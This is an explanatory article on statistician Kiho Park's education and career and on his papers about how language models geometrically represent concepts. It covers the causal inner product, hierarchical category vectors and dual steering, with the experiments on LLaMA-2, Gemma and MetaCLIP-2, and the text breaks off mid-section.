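# Kiho Park: career and research on how language models represent concepts

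## Education, collaborators and career to 2026

Kiho Park is a statistician who did his doctoral work at the University of Chicago from 2021 to 2026. He studies the vectors inside large language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. He wrote three papers with his adviser, Victor Veitch, and a few other co-authors that give a mathematical account of how these models encode concepts such as gender, language or "is an animal". This work is part of interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks.

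### Vectors, probes and steering

Given the text so far, x, a language model computes one vector λ(x), the context embedding. It also stores a fixed vector γ(y) for every token y that could come next, the unembedding vector. The two have the same length, so the model can multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The sum, λ(x)·γ(y), is the token's score, and the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities:

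P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The sign ∝ stands in for a division by the total over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

The workshop slides for *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) use the example text "He is the". If "king" scores 5 and "queen" scores 3, then "king" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "queen", because the division cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. In general, the logarithm of P(queen)/P(king) equals λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). For a given context, the relative probability of the two words therefore depends on a single difference vector.

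The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model encodes a high-level concept as a direction in its vector space. For example, if "queen" minus "king" points roughly the same way as "woman" minus "man", then one direction may represent gender in general. The idea goes back at least to work on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013.

Researchers use such directions for probing and steering. A linear probe estimates from the vector λ whether a concept is present. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) defines the probe as a vector β with an offset b, and gives the probability that the concept is present as σ(β·λ + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Steering changes λ, most simply by adding a vector v. In the example, the log-ratio of "queen" to "king" starts at −2. Adding a v whose dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king)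 is 4 raises it to +2, which makes "queen" 7.4 times as probable as "king". This also shifts the scores of all other tokens, including that of "friend" by v·γ(friend), so steering can have unintended effects. According to the 2024 slides, moving along a concept's direction should make that concept more probable without affecting concepts that vary independently of it.

By 2023, researchers were using the word "linear" for a direction that word pairs share, a probe and a steering vector. In a workshop talk that December, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) set out these three senses and said it was unclear how they relate or which is the right one. Their paper of the same title connects them through the causal inner product, a special way of measuring angles. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026)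 places this work in a "causal" branch of the literature and raises the fair objection that the definition needs pairs of opposites. Some of the features people study don't fit it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic's researchers used to steer their model Claude. The objection applies mainly to the first paper, since Park's second (2025) starts from the same gap and extends the account to features with no natural contrast.

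### Seoul, and clustering on a doughnut

Park attended Seoul Science High School from 2012 to 2015 and then Seoul National University until 2021, where, according to his CV, he took a degree in statistics and mathematical science. His earliest listed paper, "Multiplication of Integral Octonions" (2016), is a pure algebra article on an eight-dimensional number system, written with four co-authors. Towards the end of his degree, he tutored other students in mathematical statistics and won a best tutor award.

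His main work from Seoul is *Clustering on the Torus by Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Park and Kim, 2021), a statistics paper with Sungkyu Jung, a professor there, and Byungwon Kim of Kyungpook National University. The paper starts from the study of proteins. Pairs of angles along a protein's backbone summarise its shape, and biologists look for clusters among the pairs because a cluster can mark a local structure that matters to the protein's function. Because −180 degrees and 180 degrees are the same angle, each pair is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and methods built for a flat square mishandle it. The popular k-means method can cut a cluster in two if it crosses the edge of the square, and shifting the zero point can change its answer.

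Their remedy borrows from conformal prediction, a technique for drawing a region that will contain the next observation with at least a chosen probability, say 90 percent. The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the data, provided that the order of the observations carries no information. One version runs as follows:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit a mixture of bell-shaped humps adapted to angles.
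3. Use the fitted mixture to score each point in the second part, with high scores where the data are dense.
4. Keep every location on the torus that scores at least as high as a cut-off, set so that roughly the lowest tenth of the scores fall below it.

With a convenient approximation, the remaining region is a union of ellipses, and each connected part of it is one cluster. The coverage level and the fitted mixture determine the number of clusters, so users don't have to set it in advance. The method chooses both by trading coverage against the area of the region.

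The authors tried this on the spike proteins of three coronaviruses: SARS-CoV-2, a pig virus and a related bat virus. The clusters in SARS-CoV-2 looked different from those in the two animal viruses, but the authors call this difference only "potential". Jung and Hong (2022) later released the method as *ClusTorus*, a package for the statistical language R, with Park as a contributor.

None of this concerns language models, but the 2026 paper makes the same complaint about common interpretability methods, which treat a model's vector space as flat when there is little reason to expect it to be.

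### Chicago

Park began his doctorate in September 2021. In October 2022 he received the Takintayo Akinbiyi Memorial Award for Academic Excellence in Statistics, according to his home page. Between early 2022 and spring 2023 he was a teaching assistant for courses in statistical theory, statistical models and multivariate analysis. In the summers of 2023 and 2024 he was the instructor for the department's preliminary examination in theoretical statistics.

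Park's adviser, Victor Veitch, came to language models from causal inference, the study of what would change if one thing were altered and everything else stayed the same. His University of Chicago profile, dated July 2023, lists him as an assistant professor of statistics and data science and a research scientist at Google. The first paper reflects this background by defining a concept through counterfactual pairs, which are two outputs, such as "king" and "queen", that differ only in that concept.

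Yo Joong Choe, the second author, joined Chicago's Data Science Institute as a postdoctoral scholar in September 2023, after a doctorate in statistics and machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, according to the institute's page *DSI Faraco Family Postdoctoral Fellow, 2023-2025*. Park (2023) posted the preprint on 7 November. Park gave a talk on it at a workshop on causal representation learning during NeurIPS 2023 in New Orleans, and ICML accepted the full paper as a poster in 2024. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the main machine-learning conferences. Most papers they accept appear as posters, and a small share are selected for talks, called "orals".

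Yibo Jiang joined for the second paper, on categories and hierarchies. Jiang was a doctoral student in computer science at Chicago, also under Veitch, and had worked with Veitch on a separate paper about where linear representations come from. The second paper won the best paper award at the ICML 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability in Vienna. It was then selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025 in Singapore, as were 1.8 percent of submissions. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* challenges the main claims of both papers.

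By the time of the Singapore talk, Choe was also affiliated with the business school INSEAD, where he is now an assistant professor of decision sciences. Jiang has since moved to the trading firm Jump Trading. Todd Nief joined the group for the third paper, at ICML 2026 in Seoul. He has been a doctoral student in computer science at Chicago since autumn 2024, advised by Ari Holtzman, and also works with Veitch.

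### A fourth paper, on sparse autoencoders

Park is also third author of *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which uses the theory to redesign the sparse autoencoder, a popular interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will match one human concept. Larger dictionaries reproduce the vector more accurately, but they tend to split a sensible concept into several narrow ones.

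The redesign gives the dictionary two levels. The upper level holds general features such as "dog". Each general feature has a small dictionary beneath it for more specific ones, such as breeds, which the network uses only when the general feature is active. A corgi is then represented as the "dog" vector plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, which is the structure Park's second paper derives for hierarchical concepts. Training also includes an extra term, drawn from the first paper, that pushes different features towards right angles. The researchers are unsure that this term achieves its purpose, but they found that it prevents "dead" features, which the network never uses.

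They trained the network on a billion vectors from one layer of Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, as it processed Wikipedia articles in several languages. The two-level version reconstructed the vectors better than a standard sparse autoencoder across the sizes they tried, with little extra computation. That gain is weak evidence for the geometry, because the second level also adds many more features. The hierarchies the network learned, such as a "marriage" feature with separate sub-features for divorce and engagement, bear on the theory more directly.

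### The dissertation, and after

*The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a dissertation from the Department of Statistics, entered the university's repository in June 2026. The university's calendar links it to Park. He presented a master's thesis with the same title in February 2025, according to the University of Chicago's *Student Seminars* (2025) listing, and his doctoral defence was scheduled for 23 April 2026, according to its *Dissertation Defense Presentation* (2026) notice. The three studies in the abstract also match his three papers in order, covering binary concepts and the causal inner product, categories and hierarchy, and dual steering, a method for changing one concept while disturbing others as little as possible. The university restricts access to the full text.

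No record of a position after Park's doctorate has been found as of December 2026. His home page still describes him as a third-year student and has no news after December 2023. His last documented affiliation is the University of Chicago, listed on the ICML 2026 paper.

### Stated aims and views on AI

Park's published statements about the purpose of the research are joint work, so they are evidence of what the group agreed to print and only indirectly of his own opinions. Park, Choe and Veitch wrote cautiously in the abstract of their 2023 workshop paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, that if the hypothesis were true, one might hope to interpret a model by computing its concept directions, or to control its behaviour by intervening along them.

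Park and colleagues state the goal more firmly in the 2026 paper, calling understanding and manipulating internal representations central to building "trustworthy and controllable AI systems". They also write that methods based on linear representations are often brittle and have usually not matched plain fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. They take this as a sign that the theory is incomplete, which is why they develop it further. In the impact statement, they write that the work has many potential societal consequences but single out none. This wording is common in ICML papers, so it is little evidence of their views.

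Park's home page and the slides of the 2024 and 2025 talks contain nothing about AI risk or governance. Veitch has described his own research as partly about "safe and credible AI systems", and the US Office of Naval Research and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded the 2026 paper, but neither fact shows what Park thinks about AI.

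## What the three papers prove about concepts in language models

The three papers start from the softmax formula and prove what follows if a concept has a linear representation. Experiments have to determine whether a given concept has one. The theorems cover only the last layer, where the model multiplies λ by the unembedding vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that citing the theorems for earlier layers goes beyond what they prove.

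### Pairs of words and pairs of contexts

In the 2024 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, each concept has two values in a fixed order, such as male ⇒ female. The output word always shows which value applies. For example, "king" is male. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Male ⇒ female and English ⇒ French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not, because no word can be both French and Russian.

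"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" distinguishes three senses of "linear": subspace (a shared direction), measurement (a probe) and intervention (a steering vector). It builds on the subspace sense, applying it to each of a model's two sets of vectors. On the output side, a concept W has an unembedding direction γ_W if the unembedding vectors of every word pair for that concept differ by a positive multiple of γ_W. For gender, this means γ(queen) − γ(king) = α γ_W, where α may vary from pair to pair. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" then equal α λ·γ_W, where λ is the context's embedding, so γ_W acts as a linear probe for gender. It can differ from a probe trained on data. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a trained probe could pick up that correlation, but γ_W would not.

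On the input side, the paper uses pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". These change the probability of a female word but not the probabilities of concepts causally separable from gender. If the differences between their λ vectors all point the same way, that shared direction is the embedding direction λ_W. Park and his co-authors prove that it satisfies

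λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z causally separable from W.

Adding a multiple of λ_W to λ therefore raises the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" relative to "king", as a steering vector should.

An invented model with two dimensions and four words shows how the two directions differ. In this model, "king" is (0, 0), "queen" is (1, 0), "roi" is (1, 1) and "reine" is (2, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the French direction is (1, 1). A steering vector for gender must have a zero product with the French direction, so (1, −1) works. Adding it to λ raises the scores of "queen" and "reine" by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The gender direction (1, 0) is a perfect probe for gender, but adding it to λ raises "queen" and "roi" by 1 and "reine" by 2, which makes the output more French as well as more female.

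### Why ordinary angles have no guaranteed meaning

In the four-word model, the gender and French directions meet at 45 degrees. That angle depends on the choice of coordinates. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace every γ by Aγ and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Then

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ

Every score and every probability stays the same. Adding one constant vector to all the γs also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the scores for a context by the same amount.

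If A has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), the four words move to the corners of a square: "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (0, 1) and "reine" (1, 1). The two directions are now at 90 degrees, but the model behaves exactly as before. The training objective depends only on the probabilities the vectors produce, so it can't determine a single set of coordinates. In practice, penalties on large weights may favour some coordinates, but that is no reason to expect the angles in those coordinates to reflect meaning.

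*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalizes this point. A computer stores both a steering vector and a probe as a list of d numbers, but they transform by different rules when the coordinates change. Matching one with the other requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

Park proposes the causal inner product as that rule. It is any inner product under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. It can be written as ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. Multiplying by M also turns a concept's probe γ_W into its steering vector λ_W, up to length. In the four-word model, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so it turns the probe (1, 0) into the steering vector (1, −1). Researchers can then build steering vectors from word pairs, which are much easier to find than suitable pairs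 of contexts.

For each concept, the theorem requires d − 1 others that are causally separable from it and whose directions, together with its own, span the whole d-dimensional space. LLaMA-2 7B, the model in the paper's main experiments, has 4,096 dimensions, so each concept would need 4,095 others, but the experiments use 27 concepts in total.

### Estimating the causal inner product

Finding M one concept at a time is impractical, so the paper assumes that if W and Z are causally separable, then λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent for a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a random token is French doesn't help predict its gender. The two may well be correlated in running text, but the assumption covers only the vocabulary. The proof needs only zero correlation, which is a weaker condition than independence.

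Suppose also that there are d concepts, all causally separable from one another, whose directions form a basis. Scale these directions to length one under the causal inner product and make them the columns of a matrix G. Then

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. M has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and the right angles impose d(d − 1)/2 conditions on them, which leaves the d diagonal entries of D free. The authors set D to the identity, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, and say they have no principle for picking a unique D.

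The four-word vocabulary meets the independence assumption exactly, and its inverse covariance is four times the M given above. Without "reine", gender and language would be correlated across the remaining words, and the inverse covariance would no longer make them orthogonal. Real vocabularies have such gaps. For instance, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so the word has no vector of its own.

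The choice of D does not change the right angles between causally separable concepts, but it does change other angles. In the four-word model, "queen" minus "king" differs only in gender, while "reine" minus "king" combines gender and language. The angle between these two differences is 45 degrees when D is the identity. Another permitted D makes the gender direction three times as long as the French one, which reduces the angle to about 18 degrees. A cosine between partly related concepts therefore depends on this convention as well as on the model.

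When D is the identity matrix, using the causal inner product amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors and then measuring ordinary angles. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that this kind of orthogonality appears for almost any concepts.

### From directions to vectors with a length

Counterfactual pairs such as "king" and "queen" work for male ⇒ female, but "is an animal" has no natural opposite, so "dog" has no matching counterpart. A single direction can encode only a binary concept, so it can't encode a category with more than two values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}. A direction also has no fixed length, so "mammal minus animal" has no definite meaning until both are given lengths.

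In the 2025 paper, Park and colleagues use coordinates where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product. Each token y has a vector g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀), where γ₀ is an origin still to be chosen, and each context has a vector ℓ = A⁻ᵀλ. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same coordinates. An attribute such as "animal" corresponds to the set of tokens that have it. One attribute is subordinate to another if its token set lies inside the other's, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal".

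The 2025 definition of a linear representation is stricter than the one for word pairs. Adding the animal direction to ℓ must make an animal word more probable. It must also not change any concept that is causally separable from "animal" or subordinate to it, so making the output more animal-like should not, for instance, favour birds over mammals.

A length follows from this definition. Let u be the animal direction, scaled to length one. The contrast between "dog" and "cat" is subordinate to "animal", so adding u must not change the odds between them. The log-odds change by u·(g(cat) − g(dog)), so this product must be zero. The same argument applies to any two animal words, and to any two non-animal words such as "flower" and "car". All animal words therefore have one value of u·g(y), and all other words share a lower one. With the origin chosen so that the lower value is zero, the value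 for animals is a positive number b. Park and colleagues define the animal vector as v = b u, which gives

v·g(y) = b² if y is an animal, and 0 otherwise.

In the authors' words, "cat" is then exactly as much animal as "dog" is. They expect training to produce this only approximately, with values that cluster around the two levels and a spread that is small compared with b. A single origin works for d attributes only if their directions are linearly independent.

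Once the vectors have definite lengths, subtracting one from another is meaningful. The bird vector minus the mammal vector represents the contrast mammal ⇒ bird. Adding this difference to ℓ raises the scores of words for birds, lowers those of words for mammals and leaves the scores of all other words unchanged.

The paper defines a category's representation as a polytope, the solid figure whose corners are the vectors of its members. This definition implies little by itself, since any finite set of points spans a polytope. A separate proposition shows that if the model can freely set the probabilities of k mutually exclusive values, their vectors form a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. Three such vectors could not lie on one line, because no movement along that line would raise the probability of one value and keep the ratio of the other two fixed.

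### Why hierarchy gives right angles

The paper's central theorem is that the animal vector is at right angles to the mammal vector minus the animal vector. Call the two vectors v(animal) and v(mammal). Their difference has the same product with every mammal word, a lower one with every other animal, and zero with every non-animal. Adding it therefore shifts probability between mammals and other animals, so it represents the contrast "other animal ⇒ mammal". That contrast is subordinate to "animal", so adding v(animal) must not affect it. Park and colleagues conclude, "by the property of the causal inner product", that

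v(animal)·(v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

In a made-up example, "flower" is at (0, 0), "parrot" is at (2, 0) and "dog" is at (0, 2). The animal vector is (1, 1) and the mammal vector is (0, 2), and both satisfy the formula for v·g(y). The mammal vector minus the animal vector is (−1, 1), and the dot product of this difference with the animal vector is zero.

The final step of the proof depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose "dog" were at (2, 2) and the other two words stayed put. An invertible matrix turns one arrangement into the other, so both describe the same model. The animal vector becomes (2, 0), the mammal vector stays at (0, 2), and both still satisfy the formula. But the dot product of the animal vector with the difference between the two, (−2, 2), is −4, so they are not perpendicular. They are perpendicular only in coordinates where the vector for "other animal ⇒ mammal" is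 parallel to "dog" minus "parrot". The 2024 paper derives this kind of parallelism for concepts made of counterfactual pairs, under the conditions above. The 2025 proof extends it to contrasts within a hierarchy without a separate argument.

Three further right angles follow in the paper:

- The animal vector is at right angles to bird minus mammal.
- Animal minus plant is at right angles to bird minus mammal.
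- Along a chain such as organism, animal, mammal, each step is at right angles to the next.

The mammal and bird vectors are each the animal vector plus a perpendicular part. Because both include the animal vector, the theory predicts that related concepts will have similar vectors, a more distinctive prediction than orthogonality alone.

### Measuring change across the whole distribution

The theorems up to this point control the odds between chosen words. In the 2026 paper, Park and colleagues point out that the odds of "King" against "king" can stay fixed while both words lose most of their probability to other tokens. They therefore compare whole distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a starting distribution P₀ and a new one P, this is the sum over all tokens y of P₀(y) log [P₀(y)/P(y)], which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

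Write F(λ) for the logarithm of the softmax total, log Σ exp(λ·γ(y)). Substituting the softmax formula into the divergence gives

D(P₀ ‖ P) = F(λ) − F(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)·(λ − λ₀), where φ(λ) = E[γ | λ]

The vector φ is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities, and it is also the gradient of F. The formula gives the Bregman divergence, which is the gap at λ between the convex function F and the plane tangent to it at λ₀. Unlike ordinary distance, this gap generally changes if λ and λ₀ are swapped.

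If F is strictly convex, λ and φ are two sets of coordinates for the same distributions, but a straight line in one is generally curved in the other. The paper illustrates this with the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" in a model that matches text to images. Halfway between the captions' λs, an image of a black-and-white dog becomes more probable, whereas halfway between their φs, the model spreads its probability over the images that fit either caption.

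This explains what is wrong with adding a probe β to λ. A probe maps λ to the number β·λ. When λ becomes A⁻ᵀλ, β must become Aβ to keep that number the same. The average φ also changes by A, apart from a constant shift, so β and φ are the same kind of object and can be added. Because λ and β change differently, the effect of λ + β on the output depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Dual steering instead adds tβ to φ, then uses the λ that corresponds to the new φ.

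For a small step, dual steering's addition of εβ to φ means adding ε Cov[γ | λ]⁻¹β to λ. The 2024 method also multiplies by an inverse covariance, but it weights all tokens equally instead of by their current probabilities.

### The dual steering theorem

Many values of λ would bring the probe's reading β·λ to a target c. The theorem is that any minimiser of D(P₀ ‖ P) among them satisfies φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t. At a minimum, moving λ without changing β·λ doesn't change the divergence to first order. The gradient, φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), is therefore perpendicular to all such moves and must be a multiple of β.

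In an invented example, the next word after "He is my" is "father" with probability 0.4, "mother" with probability 0.1 and "friend" with probability 0.5. Changing only the gender would swap the first two probabilities and leave "friend" at 0.5. Here β is γ(mother) − γ(father), which equals (2, 0), and each step is chosen so that "mother" ends up four times as probable as "father".

| Word | Unembedding vector | Before | After adding 0.69β to λ | After adding 0.3β to φ |
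|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | (−1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| mother | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| friend | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Both methods reach the intended odds, but ordinary steering moves most of the probability to "friend", because its vector and the vector for "mother" have the same product with β. Dual steering gives exactly the desired result. Since φ is a weighted average, moving a probability of 0.3 from "father" to "mother" shifts φ by exactly 0.3β.

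To show that this holds more generally, the paper splits the divergence into two parts. The concept part measures the change in the concept, multiplied by the total initial probability of the counterfactual pairs. The off-target part measures the change in everything else, with "father" and "mother" merged into "parent". In the example, the concept part is 0.42 for both methods, while the off-target part is zero for dual steering and 0.22 for ordinary steering. If the concept part is the same for every λ with the target reading, minimising the whole divergence minimises off-target change.

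That conclusion requires an ideal probe, one that gives the concept's exact probability for every λ, including vectors far from any the model produces on real text. Park and colleagues call this "a stringent requirement", and their measurements show that real probes don't meet it exactly.

The distribution must also be factorizable, both at the start and at every λ with the target reading. This means the probability of "father" equals the probability of "male" times that of "parent", and likewise for every other pair. If "father" is three times as probable as "mother", "uncle" must be three times as probable as "aunt". For a nonzero target c, the two assumptions together require the difference vectors of all pairs to have the same length and direction, whereas the 2024 definition allows the lengths to vary. The authors accept that factorization may fail in practice.

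Without these assumptions, the φ(λ₀) + tβ result still holds. Dual steering then gives the smallest divergence from the original distribution for a given probe reading, but it is not guaranteed to disturb other concepts least.

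## What the experiments on language models measured

All three papers test their theory on small models with public weights, because the tests need direct access to the vectors. The 2024 experiments show only how one early model, LLaMA-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, represented words.

### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

Park and his co-authors tested 27 concepts. They credit 22 of these to the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs for testing analogies. Those 22 range from verb forms ("accept" and "accepts") to countries and capitals. Four of the other five are language pairs, such as English ⇒ French, and the fifth is word frequency, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which kept the lists short. There were 63 pairs for singular ⇒ plural, 11 for male ⇒ female and four for pronoun ⇒ possessive.

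Park, Choe and Veitch tested whether the differences within each concept share a direction. They left out one pair at a time, averaged the differences of the remaining pairs, and measured how far the left-out difference extends along that average. They compared the results with 100,000 random word pairs. Their conference poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, illustrates the contrast with "Paris" minus "France" for a concept pair and "chairs" minus "happy" for a random pair.

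For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs extended much further along the direction than the random ones. The exception was thing ⇒ part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Tokenization added noise throughout. The French word "est", for example, shares its token with the start of "estuary".

The test is weaker than the definition, which requires the differences to be parallel. A large projection shows only that the differences have a component in common. "Cairo" minus "France" would probably score about as well as "Cairo" minus "Egypt", since both go from a country to a capital. A baseline of random words can't distinguish the two cases.

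### Angles between concepts

The next experiment tested whether causally separable concepts are at right angles under the estimated causal inner product. A heatmap in the paper shows inner products near zero for most of the 351 pairs formed by the 27 concepts. The larger values are mostly within groups of related concepts, such as the ten that involve verbs. Values are also larger between capitalization and every language pair except French ⇒ Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters.

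Ordinary angles gave similar results in LLaMA-2, which surprised the authors. The causal inner product still did better in some cases. For instance, word frequency overlapped with many concepts that should be separable from it when measured with the ordinary inner product. The difference was much clearer in Gemma-2B, a small Google model from 2024, where ordinary angles did not reflect meaning but the causal inner product still produced angles close to 90 degrees.

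The authors also checked the assumption behind their estimate, that λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. They found no correlation for gender and English ⇒ French. This is not independent evidence, however. Since they set λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, the covariance of the two products is

λ_WᵀCov(γ)λ_Z = γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z

The right-hand side is the inner product that the heatmap already shows.

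### Probing and steering LLaMA-2

For the probing test, Park and his coauthors took 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia and scored each one by multiplying its λ by the French ⇒ Spanish direction. As predicted, French passages mostly scored below zero and Spanish ones above. The male ⇒ female direction did not separate them. The paper shows histograms but gives no accuracy figure. Language is an easy case because the score is proportional to the log-odds of a Spanish word against its French equivalent, so a model that can continue a passage in the same language should get the sign right if the direction exists at all.

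To test steering, Park and his coauthors used 15 prompts that LLaMA-2 would most likely continue with "king". Adding the male ⇒ female steering vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" and left the odds of "King" relative to "king" almost unchanged. Adding the capitalization vector raised the odds of "King" and left those of "queen" almost unchanged. Using 15 prompts adds little, because the shift is the same for every prompt. The change in log-odds is the dot product of the steering vector and the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

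The ranking of all possible next tokens does depend on the prompt. For "Long live the", it changed as follows:

| Steering strength | Five most probable next tokens, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | king, King, Queen, queen, (underscore) |
| 0.1 | Queen, queen, king, King, (underscore) |
| 0.2 | queen, Queen, (underscore), lady, king |
| 0.3 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women |
| 0.4 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women |

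Steering worked less well on another prompt, "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". "Queen" never came first, and at the two highest strengths the top word was "woman". At strength 0.2 the top token was "her", which the authors count as reflecting the concept. But "her" was already fourth before any steering, probably as the first part of "hereditary". If so, steering promoted it because it is also a female pronoun, even though the pronoun doesn't fit the sentence.

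### WordNet categories in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3

For the 2025 paper, Park and colleagues needed categories instead of word pairs, so they took them from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, then kept every category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

They estimated each category's vector in four steps:

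1. Whiten the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary.
2. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix S of the category's words.
3. Take the direction S⁻¹m, which favours directions where the words are far from the origin but close to one another.
4. Set the vector's length to the average projection of the words on that direction.

Step 2 is prone to error because Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions and a category may have only 50 words. Park and co-authors used a standard shrinkage estimate, which pulls S towards a simpler matrix. Using the mean alone as the category's vector gave noisier results.

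For a category vector v, the theory predicts that v·g(y) divided by the squared length of v is 1 for the category's words and 0 for all others. Park and his coauthors estimated each vector from 70 percent of the category's words and tested it on the other 30 percent. For most noun categories, the test words averaged close to 1, while random words averaged close to 0. This is the strongest result in the paper because the test words were not used to estimate the vectors.

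The authors then tested whether steering towards a broad category leaves the narrower ones alone. In three examples, they computed how a steering vector of length one changes the log-odds between words:

| Steering vector | Mean change for its own words (± standard deviation) | Narrower contrast | Mean change for the narrower contrast (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
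| fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The first vector multiplies the odds of a typical animal word against a plant word by about 170, and on average it has almost no effect on the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word. But the theory requires zero change for every such pair, and a shift of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds for a particular pair by more than three. The authors also estimated the vectors from the full word lists, so they did not test them on unseen words.

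Finally, Park and his coauthors measured the cosine between each parent category's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's, for example between "animal" and "mammal minus animal". With whitening, the cosines were close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as predicted, and so were those between successive steps down the hierarchy. Without whitening, the cosines were not close to zero. Related categories also had similar vectors, as the theory predicts. The results were much the same for verbs and for LLaMA-3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta. But unrelated vectors are also nearly perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, so near-zero cosines count as evidence only alongside the paper's shuffled and split-data controls.

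All these measurements use only the stored token vectors, so none requires running the model on text. They give evidence of how the model arranges its vocabulary, but only indirect evidence of how it processes a sentence. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method also can't handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as a member of "baseball player".

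*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), a later study, also supports a hierarchical pattern but explains it differently, deriving it from how often words appear near one another. In the predicted pattern, the directions along which word vectors vary most separate broad categories, and directions with less variance separate narrower ones. The pattern appears in large language models and in word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, and it doesn't require concept vectors to be exactly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular vectors therefore don't show that a model meets the strict definition from which Park and colleagues derive perpendicularity.

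### The dual steering algorithm

The 2026 paper turns from static vectors to a procedure. Park and colleagues approximate the addition of β to φ with many small steps:

1. Compute Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities.
2. Solve (Σ + rI)v = β for v, where I is the identity matrix and r is 0.005.
3. Move λ a small fixed distance in the direction of v.
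4. Repeat from the new λ until the target concept's probability reaches 0.9999.

To save computation, the authors calculate Σ from only the 20,000 most probable of Gemma-3-4B's roughly 262,000 tokens and solve the equation approximately.

Without the regularization term rI, the equation often has no solution. If the model gives almost all its probability to "father" and "uncle", Σ reflects only how those two vectors differ, and no v can satisfy Σv = β for a probe that points from "father" to "mother". Large jumps can also be a problem. Because φ is a weighted average of token vectors, it must stay within the region they enclose, and a large jump might end at a point outside that region, which no λ corresponds to.

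Adding rI makes the equation solvable in every case. Where the variance is large compared with r, it hardly changes the step. If β points in a direction with no variance, Σβ is zero and v is β/r, so the step is an ordinary steering step. Such steps spread the probability over more tokens, including "mother", and the resulting variance lets later steps follow the dual path more closely. The measured movement of φ fits this account, as it lines up better with β over the first few steps. The actual path therefore only approximates the one in the theorem.

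### Dual steering against ordinary steering

The experiments tested Gemma-3-4B on changes of verb form and changes from English to French, using text from C4, a large collection of web pages. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, on photographs and generated pictures of coloured shapes. The probes were the differences between the average λ of contexts with the concept and the average λ of contexts without it, or the same differences computed with φ.

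Both methods could push the target concept's probability close to 1. The comparison therefore concerns what else changed by the time they reached the same target probability. The paper uses three measures:

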